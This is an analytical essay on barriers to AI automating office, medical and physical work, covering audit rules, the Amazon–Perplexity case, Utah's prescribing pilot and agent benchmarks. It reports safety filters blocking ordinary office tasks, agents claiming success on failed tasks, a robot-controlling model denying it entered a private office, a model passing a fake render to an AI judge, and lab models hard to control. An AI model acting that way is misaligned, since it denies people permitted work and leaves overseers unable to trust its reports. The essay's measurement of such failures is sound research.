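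Audit rules also complicate giving an agent access. Many companies don't let the person who enters an invoice approve it, so that stealing takes two people, and they keep a log of who did what. If the agent works under the clerk's login, the log no longer shows whether the clerk or the agent made an entry. If one model both enters and approves invoices, a single error or attack can get through both steps. The manufacturer could solve this by giving the agent its own account and leaving approval with the two people who have it now. That would probably satisfy an auditor, but a person would still have to approve every payment above €5,000. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules can forbid an AI to do certain tasks at all.

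Better models would make fewer errors and should resist more attacks. It would still be unclear who pays for the remaining errors, though a good record would help persuade insurers and auditors. Software companies have let coding agents into their systems despite the same security problems, so companies evidently accept the risk when the gain is large and they can undo most mistakes, but a bank transfer to a fraudster is much harder to undo than a bad line of code.

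### Platforms that keep agents out

A manufacturer can let an AI agent use its own systems, but the agent may also need prices from a supplier's website, and only the supplier can grant that access. Some companies have begun to restrict or charge for automated access to their systems. In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns the messaging program Slack, changed its terms to bar other companies' software from exporting Slack messages in bulk. Two months later Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, started testing a system that lets sites charge AI companies each time their software collects a page.

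The main legal test so far is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. When a customer tells the Assistant to buy something, it uses the customer's own Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its shop. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

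On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon while the case continued. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, lifted the order.

The appeal depended on whether Perplexity or its customer was accessing Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, which the customer's computer carries out. Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon's servers, so the judges concluded that the customer had accessed them, with the agent's help. They also found Amazon's evidence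 of harm weak because it consisted largely of claims that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court refused to reinstate the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's agent can therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the suit continues in the lower court.

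Rijo (2026) tells retailers and publishers in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets them bar traffic from AI agents. That goes further than the judges did, because they ruled only on a temporary order and considered only the two anti-hacking laws. Amazon could still argue that Perplexity's conduct breaks its terms of service. The ruling also doesn't oblige websites to serve agents, so owners can keep trying to detect and block them.

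An agent that runs in the accounts clerk's own browser and uses her login therefore has a fairly good legal position on the supplier's portal, at least in the western United States. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker might not have one if it connected from an AI company's data centre, because that would be close to the situation that the judges said could lead to a different result. They also mentioned agents that act more independently, which developers are trying to build.

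Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban on Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." If other courts agree, platforms will struggle to use anti-hacking law to keep agents out and will have to rely on contracts and technical barriers. That would shorten the delay, but only for systems that a customer or employee is already allowed to use.

### How Utah grants permission in stages

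Utah is giving an AI authority to prescribe without trusting it fully from the start. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The company says this is a first for the United States. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

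For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. Most of the pilot's saving in medical labour therefore comes after the 500th patient.

As a rough rule, if reviewers check a set of cases and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably (with 95% confidence) below three divided by the number of cases. After 100 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. That seems acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would be mild and a patient could stop using the cream. For a drug where one serious error in 10,000 patients would be too many, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without one.

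The stages needn't take long. At 20 patients a day, Nolla's AI would finish the first stage in five days and reach the 500th patient in 25. The manufacturer could use the same scheme, letting its agent prepare payments for a person to approve, then make small payments that somebody reviews afterwards. At 2,000 invoices a month, the agent would process 500 in about a week. An AI does so much work that it can build up a record far faster than a new employee, which is a real difficulty for the view that permission must take decades.

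Someone still has to approve each use before it starts, though, and the approval covers very little. Utah has approved the AI to prescribe only a short list of acne creams. It had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but only for patients who already had a doctor's prescription. Officials would have to make another decision before the AI could treat a different condition, or treat acne in another state, and they may want to see how Utah's pilot goes first. Even if it goes well, they will learn little about whether the same AI can safely prescribe heart drugs.

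Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would like institutions to reform in much this way. They criticise people who identify an obstacle, such as the years clinical trials take, and don't discuss how to remove it. They also complain that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. So the researchers most closely associated with predicting slow change don't think all of the slowness is desirable, and would presumably welcome being wrong about some of the delays.

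### When developers hold back their own models

In late 2026 some of the delay began to come from the AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

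The training delay hardly matters for the 2027 date. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause in releases could slow deployed automation much more, because it has no fixed end and customers can't use a new model until Anthropic releases it.

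Anthropic may not be alone in this. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. They are also debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

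These reports are from the past two weeks, and either company could change course quickly, especially if a competitor released a comparable model. Customers can also keep automating work with existing models. But if the strongest models are the ones that could do most knowledge work, other companies can't begin security reviews and staged trials of them until the developers release them. The developers' caution is also likely to make buyers more nervous, since the owners of a pump manufacturer, for example, have little reason to give an agent their bank login when engineers at the company that built it are worried about controlling its successor.

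If real companies keep their best models to themselves for most of 2027, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, Brundage's prediction about what AI will be able to do could come true that year inside one or two laboratories. Other employers would be unable to use the AI, and outsiders might have trouble confirming that the prediction had come true.

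## How well models operate the software and machines that work runs on

AI models already on sale can operate most office software, either by sending commands or by looking at the screen and clicking. An agent handling the disputed pump-seal invoice would need both methods, because the manufacturer's accounting program has an API but the supplier's portal doesn't.

### Commands and clicks

An agent that uses an API exchanges messages with the program instead of viewing its screen. To look up the invoice, the agent sends a short message in a fixed format that names the record, and the accounting program returns the supplier, date and amount as text. To change the amount, the agent sends the record's number and the new value, and the program either makes the change or returns an error code. The agent needs documentation of the commands and a digital key, which the company issues and can restrict,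 for instance to reading records.

Every program has its own commands, so developers used to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI product and a program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024, saves much of this work. A developer writes one connector for a program, which gives any compatible agent a list of tools, such as "find invoice", and describes the information each one needs. The agent chooses a tool and fills in the details, and the connector passes the command to the program and returns the result. Linking 5 AI products to 40 programs would take 200 separate connections, but with a shared standard it takes 45 pieces of software, one for each product and each program.

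Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, point out that MCP connectors often rely on an ordinary API. MCP therefore does little for a program that has none. Some APIs also leave out actions that a person can take on the screen. Even a valid command can be the wrong one. For example, if the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and changes the wrong record, the accounting program will still confirm the change.

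Computer use lets an agent operate almost any program that appears on a screen. The agent receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click 612 pixels across and 340 down. Software on the computer carries out the click, waits for the page to respond and sends back a new screenshot. Early systems such as *Agent S* (2024) also gave the model a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, but newer models can work from the screenshot alone. The agent needs a login, and the website has to allow it. This method is slow and expensive because the model has to process a new screenshot after every action or small batch of actions. It can also fail when something moves between the screenshot and the click.

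Long before language models, companies automated work on screens with robotic process automation, which uses scripts that click a particular spot or button and type into a particular field. Preparing such projects is slow, and documenting the workflow takes 60% of the time in a typical process optimisation project, according to *WONDERBREAD*, a benchmark for this kind of work. If a supplier later moves its price list to a different menu, the script stops or, worse, copies a number from the wrong place, and somebody has to repair it. An agent that looks at every new screenshot has a good chance of finding the price list without a repair. UiPath, which built its business on scripted automation, now has a screen agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results.

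### OSWorld and its successors

The best-known test of computer use is *OSWorld* (2024), which has 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and the office suite LibreOffice. Each task starts with a real operating system in a preset state and an instruction for the agent. When the agent finishes, a script checks the resulting files and settings. People completed about 72% of the tasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 14.9% on OSWorld using only screenshots, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. OpenAI's first computer-use agent reached 32.6%. Amodei said in his February 2026 interview with Patel that scores had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year. Models passed the human baseline in the first half of 2026. By August, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the best specialised system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

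The later scores come from a repaired version of the test. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, describes fixes to more than 300 problems. Some tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, which also breaks scripted automation. The repairs may explain a little of the rise in scores, but surely not most of it.

According to Epoch AI's review, a near-perfect score on this test would show only that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer. Only 12% of the tasks need more than 20 steps, and the median task takes a person about two minutes. The test therefore covers work like changing a setting or reformatting a document, but leaves out most of what an accounts clerk does in a day.

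XLANG Lab published a much harder test, *OSWORLD 2.0*, in June 2026. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old reimbursement website. It has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is simulated by another model.

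Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks on the repaired original, but only 20.6% on this one. It scored 54.8% on partial credit, which is based on the checkpoints that the agent's work passes, about 27 per task. The agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their results. They seldom had trouble with clicking or typing. The models spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Some also did damage. One agent uploaded a software project and exposed a secret key inside it, and another noticed that a computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio.

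Each attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, and one in five succeeded, so each finished workflow cost roughly $350. That is more than most employers would pay a person for an hour and a half of office work. The cost has probably fallen a long way since. Steel.dev lists a self-reported result from Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, with a 28.25% success rate at $15.70 per task, or about $56 per finished workflow.

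Scores rose quickly over the summer too. On the August release of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% and earned 77.9% in partial credit, according to Vellum. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 89.3% for the newest model on OSWorld 2.1. The score is labeled "offline set, partial", which almost certainly means partial credit on the subset of tasks that don't need the live internet. Anthropic's table gives no figure for workflows completed in full, which would be lower.

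About half of the 11-point rise from 77.9% to 89.3% comes from the change of test rather than a difference between the two models, since Fable 5.1 itself scores 83.5% on version 2.1. Opus 5 has partial-credit scores of 70.6% and 75.4% on version 2.0, depending on the release and the grading. The original OSWorld, the repaired edition, version 2.0 and version 2.1 are best read as different tests. A chart that joined their scores into one line would falsely show a steep drop in performance in June 2026.

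### Office work across several programs

AutomationBench tests the other method, in which agents send commands through APIs. Zapier, a company that sells connections between business programs, released it in April 2026. The test has 47 simulated programs, including versions of Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and about 500 API commands. An agent has one tool to search the documentation for a suitable command and another to send it. The agent works from a single instruction and can't ask questions.

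Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task. A salesperson writes that the Meridian Corp deal has closed and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team under "our routing policy". The sales database contains three deals with nearly the same name. A spreadsheet has two euro exchange rates, 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January, and two entries for the customer's tier. The newer entries apply, so the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000 and the customer belongs to the top tier.

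The routing policy is in an email in the inbox. Top-tier deals go to the executive team, and also to a support team if the customer has an urgent problem open. The customer does have one, but it is listed on its parent company's record. To pass, the agent must mark the right deal, send both emails with the right details and send nothing to three other teams. A script checks only the final state of the simulated programs, not what the agent says about its work, and the agent fails if any of the six results is wrong.

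Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in April, passed 9.9% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed about 17% in June, according to LLM Stats' *AutomationBench* (2026), and Fable 5.1 reached 31.4% by early September, according to famesystems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The top entry on Zapier's list that month passed 56.3%, at $1.69 per task.

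The leading score has risen very fast, by about seven points a month. At that rate, models would pass every task in the benchmark around the middle of 2027, though the last tasks in a benchmark are often the hardest. Results also vary by department, with the best models passing 68% of the marketing and operations tasks and 65% of those in finance, but only 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources.

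How much work a model appears to complete depends heavily on the scoring method. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* uses Zapier's private tasks but scores them differently from Zapier. Gemini 4 Carbon achieves 94% of the individual objectives, such as updating a record or sending an email. Its score drops to 77.8% when objectives count only if the agent has broken no rules, and to around 54% under Zapier's all-or-nothing scoring. So the model does nearly everything required, but it fairly often also does something forbidden, such as emailing a team that shouldn't have heard about the deal. Employers might accept a missed step more easily than a forbidden action.

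Agents' own reports don't reliably show which tasks failed. In Shepard and Salimans' tests, Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91%. At the lower rate, a model that passes 54 of 100 tasks would report about 33 of its 46 failures as successes. Newer models may well report failures more accurately, but a company would want to measure this before it stopped checking their work.

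### Single programs and chains of programs

It is roughly true that models have mastered single programs but not chains of them, though Fable 5.2's scores of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 and 51.4% on AutomationBench are weak evidence for this. Only OSWorld 2.1 gives partial credit. The newer OSWorld tasks also aren't confined to single programs, since those in version 2.0 involve 2.44 programs or services on average.

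Opus 4.8's drop in score between the repaired OSWorld and version 2.0 is better evidence, because both scores count only finished tasks. Shepard and Salimans also gave models a set of simple workflows with explicit instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, passed 97% of these but 1.5% of the real test. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised phone agents have reached a "saturation point" on AndroidWorld's simpler single-app tasks.

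The number of programs doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, though, because shortening the list of 500 commands helped only a little. Shepard and Salimans found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8% when it used Zapier's simplified tools, and to 14.3% when it had only the tools that the task required. But when they added a sheet of hints for each task, saying which commands to use and roughly what information to put in them, even small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%.

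The agents' main problem was that they didn't know where to look or which of several records to trust. In terms of the integration gap, they had reach but too little context. Most models in the test by Gruenbaum and colleagues had the same problem.

A company could write its own hints. That would probably help, but the benchmark's hints were unusually good because whoever prepared them knew the answer to each task. The company's hints would have to cover cases nobody had seen yet, and writing them would require the same slow documentation that scripted automation does.

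Agents that can use both commands and clicks also have to choose between them. On the *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025), which gave agents both methods for desktop tasks, the best agent listed completed 42.1% of tasks within 15 steps. In the tests for *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 used code, files and APIs for 78% of its work, while Opus 4.7 split its work about equally between those and the screen. Both did better than MiniMax M3, which kept switching between methods and scored zero on 45% of the tasks. MiniMax M3 is a weaker model anyway, so the switching may be a symptom of its weakness rather than the cause of its low scores.

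### What the simulated offices leave out

In AutomationBench, the agent never has to log in. The websites in OSWorld 2.0 are copies that XLANG Lab runs itself, partly because real sites can change their layouts and block automated visitors. These choices are sensible for tests that others need to repeat, but they mean that neither benchmark shows whether the pump-seal supplier's website would let the agent in. Mistakes in the tests also have no real consequences, such as losing a customer because an agent emailed the wrong team, so the tests can't show how much supervision a real company would insist on.

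Developers' own safety filters are another obstacle. When Zapier tested Fable 5.1, the model's filter blocked steps in ordinary office tasks so often that the older Opus 5 had to be used on about 40% of the tasks. The 31.4% score therefore reflects the work of both models.

In other ways AutomationBench is harder than real office work. Zapier started from workflows that customers had complained its own agents handled badly, then added misleading records and conflicting rules to tasks that were too easy for early-2026 models. The share of everyday office workflows that AI can do could therefore be a good deal higher than the 54% score, especially where an agent can ask a colleague a question. Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject, but it grades tasks pass or fail on the final records, which leaves it little room to favour anyone.

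Many connections to common business software already exist. Clifton (2026), in *Introducing AutomationBench*, says that Zapier connects to more than 9,000 programs and that companies have built over 140,000 private connections to their own internal systems. For programs without a connection, computer use has gone from a curiosity to a workable but expensive method in two years. Of the three parts of the integration gap, reach is closing fastest, at least for work done on a screen. Forecasts for 2027 that assume models can't operate the software are probably already out of date.

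### Robots

Yee and colleagues estimate that about a third of US working hours go to physical work, such as counting the seals in the supplier's box. AI can take over this work only through machines that move.

Models have become much better at controlling robot arms in simulation. DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2* (2026), a Chinese article, describes RoboDojo, a public benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots. The model controls two robot arms using only camera images. On the simulated tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its table covers only the simulated tasks. Results on the 18 real tasks would be more informative, because simulated objects don't slip or bend exactly as real ones do.

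Models have also improved at operating physical machines. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who weren't robotics experts to program a robot dog. The best Claude model of the time helped one team, but couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise the next year with Opus 4.7 and no human help. The model was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks that people had completed. Much of this improvement probably reflects models' skill with software, since connecting to an unfamiliar robot and programming it is largely coding. Ilie and colleagues say that language models are still far from having solved robotics.

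Models that control robots still have serious trouble understanding their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but often misread what was around them when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 went into a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had been there. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often a household robot would go wrong. But they show that a model's good behaviour in text is weak evidence of how it will behave when it controls a robot, so a buyer would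 have to test it again.

Specialised robots already weld cars in factories and drive paying passengers. Most physical jobs would require general-purpose robots, which could switch between tasks such as counting seals and loading a van. People have long predicted that these robots would arrive too early. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who expected one in every Korean household by 2020. They still think the evidence that robots are coming is growing, partly because general models such as GPT-6 Astra have begun to beat systems built specially for robots at handling objects.

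Even after a sudden breakthrough in robot control, robots would spread more slowly than software because manufacturers have to build each one, and workplaces have to install it and make it safe for the people nearby. Manufacturers could send improved software to robots already in place, but there are far too few general-purpose robots for that to cover much of the world's physical work by the end of 2027.

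## How often AI completes paid projects when access is supplied

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on freelance projects that people have already been paid to complete. The organisers give each agent the files and software it needs, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. An agent that can operate a drawing program still fails if a client wouldn't accept its drawing. Since the agents already have access, their scores mostly reflect ability.

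### How the index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the job platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Professionals had spent over 6,000 hours on these projects, at a total price of about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

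Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The AI agent receives only the brief and the files. Three judges compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged reliably, because nearly all the results were failures. Two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's results become more complex. Outsiders also can't check much of the judging, because the organisers keep 230 projects private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info" in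 its directory of benchmarks.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average. The agents did well at jobs such as separating a singer's voice from the music, designing logos and writing reports. But the judges found poor quality in 46% of all submissions and missing parts in 36%. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

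The test conditions may have caused some of those failures. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. The organisers then extended the time and added programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 3.75% of the projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

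### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The organisers published a new round of results in July 2026, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the conditions. Each agent had a full Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. It could type commands or use the screen, had up to 24 hours, and got a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which cost more to run.

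Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's Chinese article *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, so the organisers probably ran the remaining 22 later and Fable 5 completed three of them.

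Even Fable 5's better-looking results often had obvious flaws. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone replacing its emerald-cut one. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The organisers thought clients would have rejected the ring, the model's tree-care advertisement and its bathroom design.

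Part of the rise since October 2025 must come from the better conditions. The organisers say the critic improved results but don't say by how much, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the new models.

Using AI wasn't necessarily cheaper than hiring a person, either. At the full budget of $150 per attempt and roughly one success in six, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. The true cost was lower because many attempts didn't use the whole budget, but a client would also have to pay somebody to find the one good result among six.

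The newest scores are much higher. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is roughly twice the next-highest score in the same table, 21.3% for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8%, and Fable 5.1 scores 17.9%, barely higher than Fable 5.

Better vision and design may explain much of this jump. The index contains a lot of visual work, and Fable 5.2's score on one chart-reading test also rose, from 44.8% to 73.4%. On a test of more ordinary knowledge work, it gained less than five percentage points. But vision can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well and completes only half as many RLI projects.

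We can make a rough projection from the odds of success (successes divided by failures). These rose from about 0.026 in the first results to 0.70 with Fable 5.2, a factor of 27 in just over a year. At that rate, the best model would complete 90% of the projects by late summer 2027. If we use Opus 5.5's score as the latest point instead, the date is around mid-2028. Neither estimate is reliable, because the test conditions changed and a single model accounts for about half of the rise. But AI could plausibly be able to do most work of this kind by the end of 2027.

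### What the scores say about access

The agents had the files, the programs and permission to use them, so they failed mostly because they lacked ability. However, Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so the agents had to use substitutes that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. The agents also worked from a single brief and couldn't show the client a draft or ask a question, as a freelancer can. But lack of access doesn't explain why Fable 5 gave the ring crude prongs. For this kind of work, the failures support Patel's argument that models lack abilities.

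The successes are much weaker evidence about whether AI could do similar work inside a company. The organisers checked that every brief was complete and asked the freelancers for anything missing. They excluded tutoring and other projects that required contact with the client, as well as teamwork such as project management. The remaining projects don't require the agent to learn crucial unwritten facts from colleagues, handle records that change while it works, or get a payment approved.

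Nearly all of the projects were also work that someone had already outsourced, so they pass Gwern's outsourcing test. Work that companies keep for their own staff may well be harder to hand over, even to an AI with the same skills.

The index could also underestimate what AI can do, because models are especially good at programming and the organisers left out back-end programming, which produces the parts of a website that users don't see. They excluded it because the judges have to inspect each result in a web viewer. The final projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so 41.3% isn't an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do, let alone the share it is doing.

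### Longer projects weren't harder

The organisers also compared the models' success rates with the time professionals had spent on each project. Success rates stayed about the same or rose slightly as human time increased, whereas on METR's software tasks, models do worse on longer tasks.

The organisers say this is because AI's abilities are uneven. Models fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game that runs in real time, yet they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham add that many of the long projects involve a lot of fiddly detail. For example, a freelancer reported spending 60 hours modelling a pair of earbuds in 3D and making five animations of their features.

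This weakens one argument for early automation, that once AI's time horizon on software reaches months, it will also complete everything else that takes months. It also weakens the opposite argument, that AI must master long projects before it can do valuable freelance work. In an office job, the last tasks AI learns to do could be ones that take a person five minutes.

The finding needs more data. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 15 projects and Fable 5 on 38, so if we divided the projects into five groups by length, each group would contain about three successes for GPT-5.5 and eight for Fable 5. With so few successes, we could miss a moderate decline in the success rate as projects get longer. The comparison also mixes fields. A long animation may well be harder for AI than a short one, even if both are easier than transcribing a song.

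### An AI judge was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the organisers built an AI judge. It opened both sets of files in the right programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted its threshold so that its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' rate, about 3.3%. They then used it to evaluate two newer models.

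The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, while the human judges accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking relative progress, but it overestimated the share of work these new models could do by factors of 2.9 and 2.3, respectively.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because checking this work requires many of the same skills as doing it. One project asked for realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a poor 3D model and used an image generator to create an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from that model. To notice this, the judge had to open the model and examine its shapes. A judge that uses 3D software poorly is likely to trust the picture.

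A company that uses AI to check AI's work could have the same problem. If GPT-5.5 did 100 such projects, the judge would approve about 18, and at least 11 or 12 of those would be unacceptable to a client. The company would have to pay people to check the work or let its customers find the mistakes.

It also matters who judged Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's table doesn't show. If an AI judge had made the same error with this model, the true score would be only about 14% to 18%, but the other scores in the table make that unlikely. The same correction would lower Fable 5.1's score to between 6% and 8%, about half of what human judges gave the older Fable 5. Still, 41.3% would be stronger evidence if the index's organisers confirmed it.

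### How other work tests compare

Brand and Burnham compare the index with two other tests of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet. Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and can rate the two as tied. Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent works with a messy set of files, many of them irrelevant, and another model grades its answer against a list of required facts.

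In February 2026, the best models won or tied on 74% of GDPval's tasks, passed 30% of APEX-Agents' tasks and completed 4% of RLI's projects. These scores are ten months old and predate the large gains on RLI, so they are mainly useful for comparing the tests. GDPval was already the closest of the three to its ceiling.

Models' scores on these tests don't follow the order of how long the tasks take people. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average and those on APEX-Agents take two, yet models did much better on GDPval. One likely reason is that GDPval supplies only the relevant files, whereas an agent on APEX-Agents has to find them. Mercor's task writers also revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for models. RLI's projects come with clean files too, but they require pictures, sound and 3D models, which were harder for AI than text and spreadsheets. The tests also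 use different standards of success, so the gaps between their scores don't precisely measure differences in difficulty.

GDPval may also be slightly too easy because, as Brand and Burnham found, about 5% of its tasks are set at a date that has passed. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but a model that can search the web can look up what happened.

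More recent tests show similar differences. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers long professional workflows in 55 sub-industries, the best model passes 45.9% of the tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents handle changing duties over a nine-hour day while following an organisation's rules. The best model, Fable 5.2, did surprisingly well, completing 69.6% of these days, but 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. ORGWorld covers some of what RLI leaves out, but it is still a simulation.

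Brand and Burnham argue that even near-perfect scores on the three tests they reviewed wouldn't mean that AI could replace whole professions. Workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems right for employees, whose jobs include much that these tests omit. Their argument is less reassuring for freelancers, who often sell self-contained projects like those in RLI. If a client can get an acceptable logo from an AI, the designer loses the commission, even though AI can't do everything a designer does.

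### A researcher tries to automate his own job

Benchmarks need tasks that others can repeat and grade, which excludes a lot of ordinary work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho suggests that people test agents on a few of their own regular tasks. He tried this in February 2026 with three tasks from his workplace, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

Ho first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model that Epoch had published. The site lets users change the model's more than 40 parameters and see how the forecasts respond. Claude Code had the research paper and the original site as references. It quickly made a working website, but many of the forecasts were badly wrong, and users couldn't compare different settings. He suspected the hardest part was getting the model's calculations to run stably, which would probably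 require someone to study many graphs and make repeated corrections.

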